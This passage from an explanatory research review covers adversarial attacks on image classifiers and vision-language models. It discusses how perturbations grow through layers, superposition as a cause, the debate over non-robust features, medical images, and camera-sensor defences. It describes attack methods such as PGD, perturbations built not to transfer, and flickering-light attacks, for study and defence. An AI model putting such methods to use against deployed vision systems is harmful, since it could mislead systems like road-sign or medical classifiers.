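| Altered in one gradient-sign step | 69% | 45% | 26% | 23% |
| Altered in many steps | – | 18% | 8% | 5% |

By layer 4, the single-step attack had moved about a quarter of the digits closer to a wrong class. But most of the damage appeared in later layers, as it did in Renkhoff and colleagues' experiments on the same type of network.

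*DeepDefense* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a disturbance can grow with depth. A layer's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a small change in its input, and the gains of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a gain of 1.5 each could enlarge a disturbance by up to about 58 times. This is an upper limit, because the change that one layer enlarges most may not be the one the next layer enlarges most.

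In practice, the disturbance grows unevenly. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured its growth from step to step in 12 combinations of network and dataset. It grew at some step by more than the normal range for cropping, mirroring or random noise in 87.5% of attacked pictures, but in only 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The largest jump usually came at the last step on CIFAR-10 and in the last block of layers on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it came in the last block of the ResNet networks but in the first block of the VGG networks.

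On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total, but this figure partly reflects Yun and colleagues' decision to add growth factors that actually multiply. Suppose four steps each double a disturbance and a fifth multiplies it by 16. The fifth step contributes 16 of 24 to the sum, or 67%, but only half of the growth, because multiplying by 16 equals four doublings and the other steps supply four more.

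An error can also develop across many layers. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an expert on adversarial attacks used a visualisation tool to find out why ResNet-101 labelled an altered image of a panda as a monkey. In a deep layer, the neurons that detect a panda's black ear had not responded. The expert traced this to a group of neurons in a much earlier layer that normally detect boundaries between black and white but had failed to detect the outline of the ear. The perturbation had also made a spot near the ear resemble an animal's eye, and later layers combined this spot with a dark stripe into a monkey's face.

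The expert traced other missing panda features to the same early neurons, which supports this account. A stronger test would have been to restore the missing outline and see whether the label changed back to "panda".

### Retraining one part at a time

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks and trained each network on either ordinary or adversarial pictures. They then chose a cut-off, reset all the blocks on one side of it, and retrained them on the other kind of picture while keeping the weights of the remaining blocks fixed. The resulting network could have early layers trained on adversarial pictures and late layers trained on ordinary ones, or the reverse.

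Siddiqui and Breuel found that, on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, their networks withstood attacks only if the early blocks had been adversarially trained. Training only the late blocks this way was not enough. When they retrained the first two blocks of a robust network on ordinary pictures, the network lost its robustness, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. In ResNet-18, the benefit of adversarial training built up over the first seven layers and then levelled off. When they tried every combination of blocks in that network, the early blocks were still essential.

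The result is less clear for larger pictures. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered too, though robustness was still poor if the first two blocks had been trained only on ordinary pictures. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the first blocks can't provide robustness by themselves here because most of the network's parameters are in later blocks. But on ImageNet they tested only ResNet-50, with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation and an ε of 4/255. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

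They also drew two-dimensional maps of the features that ordinary and altered pictures produced in ResNet-50. The two groups already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. An altered dog that the network labels "cat" therefore doesn't simply produce the features of a real cat.

This and the panda case, in which the altered picture's path through the network merged with a real monkey's, can both be true. Cao and colleagues followed only the neurons that the network needed for its label. The activity of those neurons has to become similar by the end, because both pictures get the same label. The altered panda could activate enough monkey features to get the label "monkey", along with many other features that no real monkey would.

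### Too many features for the space

A layer passes on a fixed number of values, called its dimensions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. ResNet-18, for example, calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 values. Networks can fit in the extra features by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In a plane, for instance, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Activating a feature then also changes the readings of the features it overlaps with.

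This interference does little harm with ordinary pictures, which usually activate only a few features at once. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary pictures never produce.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the most effective perturbation for a simple linear network of this kind. Take an invented network with three inputs, a, b and c, which measure the evidence for the classes A, B and C. The correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, in which it stores the inputs along these directions:

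A: (1, 0)

B: (0, 1)

C: (−0.6, 0.8)

The stored values are therefore a − 0.6c and b + 0.8c. The network reads each class's score along the same direction in which it stored the input, so the scores for A and B are

score of A = a − 0.6c

score of B = b + 0.8c

B's lead over A = b − a + 1.4c

The evidence for C should not affect the choice between A and B, yet c has the largest weight in the last line. For a perturbation of a given length, B's lead rises most if the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight:

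δ ∝ (−1, 1, 1.4)

In general notation, this is δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_B − w_A), where the columns of W are the directions in which the network stores the inputs, and w_A and w_B are the directions along which it reads the scores for A and B.

Suppose the evidence is (1, 0.7, 0), so the network correctly outputs A. The attacker adds (−0.1, 0.1, 0.14), which gives (0.9, 0.8, 0.14). Class A still has the most evidence, but its score is now 0.9 − 0.084 = 0.816, while B's is 0.8 + 0.112 = 0.912, so the network outputs B.

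With a third dimension, C could have a direction at right angles to the other two, and B's lead over A would be b − a. The network would then rank B above A only if there was more evidence for B.

### Evidence for superposition

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind and attacked them with PGD, a step-by-step search, which found almost the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0.00.

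This agreement is expected with or without superposition, because the search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of one class's lead over another. Better evidence comes from varying the amount of superposition. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, and so no superposition, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of dimensions, the networks became easier to attack as the number of classes increased.

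The theory also suggests why attacks transfer. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles to each other, the formula gives the same perturbation for both, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often inputs occurred together in the training data:

- With unrelated inputs, networks that started from different random weights developed different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred.
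- When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When a common pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Objects in real photographs also occur together in regular ways, so the same mechanism may help attacks to transfer between image classifiers.

The team then tested vision transformers, which are more realistic. They forced the features through a narrow layer just before the class scores and examined the side effects of attacks. One attack that turned "truck" into "car", for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared such side effects with those predicted from the angles between the class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. The average correlations were:

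| Picture collection | One dimension per five classes | One per two classes | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The theory works best for networks that are too inaccurate for most uses. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, only 58.7% of unaltered pictures were labeled correctly, compared with 89.3% with ten dimensions. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the correlation was only 0.16, so interference between class directions can't be the whole explanation.

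Crowding can also occur without a deliberately narrow layer. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, can reduce the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a CIFAR-10 transformer, that number fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

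Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. They trained small artificial networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

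Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it there. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. Its errors were smaller for versions of ResNet18 trained against stronger attacks, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training might make the layer's output easier to rebuild for other reasons.

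They also counted how many features a picture activated. A many-step attack increased the number by 12–39% up to the third block of layers, and to 2.8 times the original in the fourth. This fits the finding that ordinary and altered pictures have little in common after the fourth block. A single-step attack increased the number in that block by only 2%, so not all attacks activate many extra features in the late layers.

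### Do the findings conflict?

Siddiqui and Breuel attribute the vulnerability to the early layers, while Stevinson and colleagues found interference just before the class scores. The network with three classes shows how both can be right.

Suppose an experimenter retrains only the late layer, which reads the scores, and leaves the early layer, which stores the inputs, unchanged. The goal is to make B's lead b − a again, with no contribution from c. But the only combination of the two stored values that weights a by −1 and b by +1 also weights c by 1.4. Retraining the late layer therefore can't remove the interference without distorting the comparison between A and B.

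Now suppose the experimenter retrains only the early layer. It could store C at a quarter its previous strength, along (−0.15, 0.2), which would reduce c's weight in B's lead from 1.4 to 0.35. The attack would then fail, as would any other perturbation of the same length on that input. But on an input of (0, 0, 1), which contains evidence only for C, C's lead over B would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05.

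This experimenter would find that adversarial training helps only in the early layer, as Siddiqui and Breuel found on CIFAR-10. But the error arises because there are too few dimensions between the layers, and adding a third dimension would also have fixed it. Retraining shows where developers can make a network robust, which is not necessarily where the error arises.

The retraining experiment still makes it unlikely that the features were sound and only the late layers misclassified them. If that were the case, adversarial training of the late layers should have helped.

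A more direct test would copy selected features from the network's run on the original picture into its run on the altered picture and check whether the label changes back. Copying an entire layer's output would prove nothing, because all later layers would then receive the same values as they did for the original picture.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a connector converts the features into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. An error can begin in any of these parts.

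Such models still make simple visual mistakes without any attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. Two AI judges attributed 73% and 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and the models did worst on them.

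Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its reliability score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. The score measures how often a model answers four versions of a question correctly in four attempts each.

The 73% figure depends on which questions the team chose. Of the 544 questions, 58% included a picture, and the team kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development.

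A "perception error" in this sense may come from either the encoder or the language model. The judge compared the model's answer with the question, the picture and the correct answer, but this comparison couldn't show whether the encoder had missed something or the language model had failed to use it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, warns that wrong answers can also come from misunderstanding the task, faulty reasoning, the answer format or a mistake by the judge.

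Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read a particular fact from a model's internal values. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two fairly small models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 pictures. If a model called a red traffic light green, the probe checked whether the model's internal values for that part of the picture still favoured "red" over other colours.

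The probe found evidence for the right answer in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can detect evidence that isn't there, the team also tested it on copies of the pictures in which the evidence was harder to see. This test gave conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves on these copies.

Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, so the probe was probably detecting something the models could use.

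Other studies suggest that encoders often preserve information that the rest of the model fails to use. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could read the positions of objects in charts from three models' encoders with 100% accuracy, but less accurately from the layers of their language models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a model's answer barely changed when the picture did. Probes on the encoders of six models could distinguish the changed pictures from the originals with 72–79% accuracy.

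The second result is weaker than it looks. If half the pictures were changed, guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe could also detect that a picture was changed even if the encoder lost the detail needed for the answer.

The connector is another possible weak point. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes models that suddenly failed to locate objects, although closely related encoders gave good results in other models. The paper suggests that the connector lost the spatial information or that the language model could not use it. A weak encoder does not always cause a wrong answer. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual features in three models and found that the language model could largely compensate.

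Probes can mislead as well. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) says that researchers need control tasks to interpret a probe's accuracy, since a probe can learn a task by itself. It adds that differences in accuracy between layers do not measure how much information was lost. A language model may still contain a fact that a simple probe can no longer read.

Findings about ordinary errors may not apply to adversarial attacks. An ordinary error arises wherever the model is weak for a given picture, but an attacker who knows the weights can target a particular part of the model. If a perturbation makes the encoder represent a red light as green, the language model receives no evidence of red, and the remedy is a more robust encoder. If the evidence for red survives and the model still answers "green", the error begins after the encoder. Running the probe from Veikherman and colleagues on attacked pictures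 would help distinguish these cases.

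## Does the classifier misread the image or use real patterns that people miss?

So far, this report has counted a wrong label as a failure of interpretation whenever people could still recognise the object in the recorded image. That assumes the network made a mistake, but a network trained on thousands of photographs may have found patterns that people overlook and that do distinguish cats from deer. If an attacker adds the deer pattern to a photograph of a cat, a network that labels the result "deer" has detected something that is in the picture.

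### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave such patterns a formal definition. In the simplest case there are two classes, with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

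E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0

It is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose certain pixels are on average two brightness steps lighter than normal in pictures of cats and two steps darker in pictures of dogs. Pointed ears change another group of pixels by 60 steps. An attacker with an ε of 8 can turn the +2 into −6, which is stronger evidence for a dog than the average of −2 in real dog pictures, but can only reduce the 60-step change from pointed ears to 52.

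Ordinary training reinforces any useful feature, robust or not, so it does not favor the ears over the faint pattern.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, under which every cat might become a deer, for example.
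3. They altered the photograph slightly until the classifier reported the target class.
4. They made the target class the photograph's new label. A person would see an obvious cat labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these relabelled pictures alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes. The new classifiers labelled these shares of the test photographs correctly:

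| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target classes by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second classifier recognised many deer in normal photographs, so the perturbations for "deer" must have contained something that also occurs in those photographs. If they had contained only a quirk of the first classifier, the second would still have learned to associate that quirk with the word "deer", but this would not have helped it in the test, because normal photographs of deer would not contain the quirk.

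The fixed rule produced lower scores but is better evidence that the classifier uses real patterns. Under this rule the visible shapes are misleading, because every picture of a cat is labeled "deer". A classifier that learned only the shapes would get almost every test picture wrong, so the 43.7% score should be compared with a score near zero, not with the 10% expected from guessing.

With random target classes, part of the success comes simply from visible shapes. A perturbation towards "deer" makes them very slightly more deer-like, and a new classifier can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier using only ten features that small changes cannot reverse. It labelled 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after training on the random version, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule version, which is worse than guessing.

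Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the second classifier was just copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that features pass from one classifier to the other, but pointed out that the copied features would not help classify normal photographs unless they predicted the labels there too. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the features predict the labels in this collection of photographs, which is a weaker claim than saying they are properties of deer.

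Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether shared non-robust features could explain why attacks transfer. They trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made using a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

### Attacks that carry no evidence

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that contain no useful features. The attack looks for a small change to the image x that minimises

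L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the false label t. The second keeps ten other networks, fᵢ, at the correct label y. The attacker therefore avoids any change that the other networks would also take as evidence for t. Nakkiran compared this method with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255, and repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment with both:

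| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling: correct labels on normal pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling: labels that follow the false rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The classifier trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned to call cat-shaped animals "deer", as a person who trusted the labels would have, and it learned nothing about real deer from the perturbations.

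Even with ordinary PGD, the new classifier followed the false rule more often than it gave the correct label. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, the classifier gave the correct label more often than it followed the rule (33.2% versus 27.3%). In this experiment, how strongly a network relies on non-robust features therefore depends on the kind of perturbation.

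Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data contain no faint useful pattern. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet18 had been trained to reproduce 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of only 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer for almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from memorising wrong labels.

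Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. Their paper had already noted that adversarial examples can have other causes. They replied to Nakkiran that they were making the narrower claim that a network that relies on non-robust features will remain unsafe even if such bugs are fixed. They also saw the results as support for their explanation of transfer, because the attacks from which a new classifier learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer.

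The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is more convincing than the definition of non-robust features it was meant to support. Nakkiran considers that definition empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all normal images and differs only on altered ones. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a related case by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that such mixtures could not have produced their results. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a new classifier would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label and would fail on normal photographs.

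### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to sort individual attacks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network in the same way but from different random starting weights. They then measured how much an attack changed the copies' average output:

score = JS(original, attacked) / typical JS between normal images of the two classes

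The Jensen–Shannon distance (JS) measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the outputs for normal pictures of cats and deer are typically 0.8 apart. If an attack that turns "cat" into "deer" moves the copies' output by 0.04, the score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so their output hardly changed. Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means the copies' output changed about as much as if a normal picture of a deer had replaced one of a cat.

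The method assumes that all copies learn the same predictive features, so an attack that fools only one copy must exploit a quirk of that copy. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails where performance varies a lot between training runs. If one copy learned a real feature that the others missed, the score would misclassify an attack on that feature as a bug. The opposite error could occur if all copies crowd their features together in the same way. Attacks on this shared flaw, which is the weakness that Gorton and Lewis blame, would then look like attacks on real features.

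A second test doesn't use the copies' reactions directly. During training, the networks had seen randomly mirrored, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures, so the features they learned should survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to attacked images, with an ε of 16/255:

| Attack | Kept the target label | Returned to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
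| Built not to transfer (Nakkiran's method) | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The large gap is good evidence that the two kinds of attack work differently. It also fits the results the team got when they repeated the relabelling experiment. Classifiers trained on ordinary attack images scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, but those trained on attacks built not to transfer scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing.

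The mix of bugs and shared features in ordinary attacks depends on how much the attacker may change. The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1:

| ε | Conventional training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
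| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can vary slightly without increasing the network's errors. It made bugs rarer, but an attacker still needed to change pixels by only about three brightness steps on average to manipulate shared features, the same as with conventional training. Adversarial training raised this to about 13 steps. Sharpness-aware training therefore reduced one weakness but not the other, which suggests that they are separate.

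The figure of 0.2% at an ε of 8/255 means that ordinary PGD rarely produces bugs at that strength, not that few exist. Nakkiran's attack found them in nearly every picture with the same limit. A 100-step attack may also continue long after the label has changed and add shared features that weren't needed to change it.

### Do other learning methods find the same patterns?

Li, Wang and colleagues make the best case against treating non-robust features as real in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They argue that a pattern can predict labels without capturing anything about the object. If someone put the same small mark on every training picture of a cat, a classifier would learn the mark, even though the mark is not a property of cats. In their view, a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways.

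The team extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and made versions of two image datasets that each contained only one kind. They trained networks on these versions in four ways, one using labels and three using tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise from it. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the objects from what each network had learned.

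On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of its full-image accuracy when it used only non-robust features, but a network trained to remove noise reached only 14.1%. With robust features, they reached 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to match different versions of the same image reached 79.1% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 43.3% with non-robust ones.

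Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that the features suited such networks best. They also set a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues, who asked only whether a feature predicts the label, so a feature can predict the label and still fail Li and colleagues' test.

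### Medical images

In medicine, a pattern that people overlook could be a real sign of disease. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of 32-by-32-pixel medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used random target classes and an ε of 4/255.

In all five collections, classifiers trained only on the relabelled pictures did much better than chance. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. These figures average the accuracy for each class, so every class counts equally. Mouton and colleagues attribute these results to non-robust features alone, but because the targets were random, the faint visible cues that Goh found could also have contributed,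 at least in the collections with many classes.

They also compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. Both took the normal test and another with artificially degraded pictures, for example with blur, noise or different contrast:

| Collection and test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.55% | 76.08% |
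| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features therefore seem to help when new pictures resemble the training pictures, and to do harm when the picture quality changes. A hospital that buys a new scanner might lose the benefit even if no one attacks its classifier. Mouton and colleagues caution that they tested only artificial changes, and that training on degraded pictures could narrow the gap.

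The experiment can't show where the patterns come from. A faint texture might reflect diseased cells, or it might come from the way a laboratory stained or photographed its slides. Either kind of texture would predict the label within one collection, but only one caused by diseased cells would be likely to predict it in every hospital.

### Photographs that nobody has altered

Non-robust features may also cause errors in normal photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a conventionally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs:

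| Conventional network | Adversarially trained network | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 33,071 (66.1%) |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 (4.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 (19.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network labelled correctly. They suggest that non-robust features "jammed" the conventional network by drowning out the visible evidence. When they removed fine detail from these photographs, the conventional network labelled 31.8% correctly.

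This recovery is weaker evidence than it appears. The group contains only photographs that the conventional network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and any change to the pictures could only raise it. Many of the network's decisions may also have been close. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the group and brought 873 new ones in, so the total barely changed. Zhang and colleagues take this turnover as a sign that jamming is a persistent property of the network and its data, but close decisions would produce a similar turnover. Running the same comparison on two conventionally trained networks would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation.

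In another test, the fine detail of a jammed photograph misled the conventional network only in its original picture. The team combined this detail with the coarse structure of a different photograph that both networks had recognised. The conventional network then repeated the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random. When the team recombined a jammed photograph's own two parts, it kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time.

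The misleading patterns were also specific to a type of network. When two different types were compared, typically less than 15% of the photographs in either jammed group were also in the other. In these respects, the jammed photographs resemble Crawford and colleagues' bugs more than the shared, predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

### Real features, noise or artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate overlooks a third possibility besides real features and random noise. Some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise when a method of observation interacts with the world. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is useful evidence of where a lamp is and how bright it is, but the flare is not an object in the scene, and its shape and colour depend on the lens as well as the lamp.

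Buckner gives an example from his own life. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged shape spread across his field of vision. He had no other migraines of this kind in the country, so the shape perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But it was not a feature of the forest, because medicine that stopped the migraine would have removed the shape and left the forest unchanged.

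By this argument, the relabelling experiment can show that a pattern is more than noise, but not that it belongs to the object. A pattern may belong to the object even if people can't see it. Some birds, for example, have an additional type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people can't.

Researchers would need to know how a pattern arises before they could decide whether to trust it. Early image generators, for instance, left faint checkerboards in their pictures. Once researchers had traced these to the step size of one operation in the network, they could reduce or remove them. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce, and suggests several ways to begin:

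- **Classify the patterns.** Goh's mixtures of a useful and a useless feature are a first example of a type that science could do without, because the useful part works better alone.
- **Compare different methods.** If networks with different designs and training all find a pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.
- **Intervene.** If changing the pattern's supposed cause changes other things as predicted, the pattern is probably more than an artefact.

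The later experiments can be read as partial tests of this kind. Non-robust features lost most of their usefulness when Li and colleagues changed the learning method, but kept much of it when Ilyas and colleagues changed the type of network. Crawford and colleagues' copies shared a design and a training method, so their agreement could be an artefact of either.

Buckner also warns that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on people's purposes. The director of a *Star Trek* film, for example, deliberately filled it with lens flares. A pattern from a laboratory's staining method would be a nuisance in a diagnosis but good evidence of where the slide came from.

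### When is a wrong label a misreading?

The network's training rewarded it for learning any pattern that predicts labels, including patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon", since people choose which changes should not matter. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, adds that calling the network's answer a blunder may be a human-centred prejudice. Networks have predicted how proteins fold better than specialists could, perhaps by using patterns that no person can grasp, and few scientists would give up such predictions just because the patterns are hard to understand.

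This defence is strongest for computer-generated fooling images, which have no true class, and much weaker for road signs. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, whatever patterns a network finds in the stickers, and the driver's duty to stop does not depend on how human vision works.

The opposing case is strongest for Nakkiran's attacks, which contain nothing that predicts the false class. A network that obeys them has made a plain error. If the pattern does normally predict the class, the error lies in the conclusion the network draws from it. Suppose a faint pattern occurs in 90% of deer pictures and 10% of cat pictures, and both animals are equally common. A picture with the pattern then shows a deer with a probability of

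0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If an attacker adds the pattern to every cat picture, the probability falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

The network still detects the pattern correctly, but the pattern is no longer evidence of what the image shows. The animal's shape is as informative as before, and a network that gave it enough weight would still classify the image as a cat. People also respond very slightly to such perturbations, but they rarely give them more weight than the shape.

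In both cases the attack is a failure of interpretation, because the recorded image still supports the right answer. A remedy that removes a useful pattern will probably lower accuracy on normal pictures, while one that removes a bug need not. With the tissue slides, adversarial training removed a useful pattern and lowered normal accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

This question also affects the choice of reference observer. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a stop sign, because people decide what a stop sign is, but they are less reliable at judging whether a tissue slide shows cancer. If a pathologist and a network disagree about an unaltered slide, the network may have found a real pattern that the pathologist missed. An investigator would need independent evidence, such as the later course of the disease, to determine which was right.

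## Which protections work against which kind of failure?

Most protections cover only sensing or only interpretation, so anyone who buys or builds a vision system needs to know which stage each protection covers. For example, a filter that blocks infrared light stops attacks that rely on infrared, but it doesn't stop sticker attacks because it lets through the visible light that stickers reflect.

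### Keeping false signals out of the image

Xiao and colleagues compared defences for sensors of all kinds and rated how much trouble each one causes. These are their ratings for the defences most relevant to cameras:

| Defence | Cost | Effect on normal use | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the sensor responds to | Low | Low | Medium |
| Shielding | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Better electronic filters | Medium | Medium | High |
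| Randomised readout | Low | Medium | Low |
| Detecting anomalies | Medium | Medium | High |
| Redundant sensors | High | High | High |

An infrared filter defeated the infrared-lamp attack by limiting the light the sensor responds to. The filter's effect on normal use is rated "low", but that rating does not hold for car cameras that need infrared light to see at night.

Shielding puts a barrier around the sensor. Metal can keep radio waves away from a camera's wiring, and padding can dampen sound. Neither can cover the lens, which has to admit visible light, so shielding does not protect against a bright lamp. Electronic filters inside the sensor suppress electrical signals at frequencies the measurement does not need, but they cannot remove interference at the frequencies it uses.

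Randomised readout works against flickering light. The usual attack produces solid stripes because a rolling shutter exposes the rows in a fixed order. Suppose the camera exposes them in a random order that the attacker does not know. A lamp that is on for a tenth of the readout still brightens about a tenth of the rows, but these rows are now scattered across the picture. Software could estimate a damaged row from the rows above and below it, which are both undamaged with a probability of about

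0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

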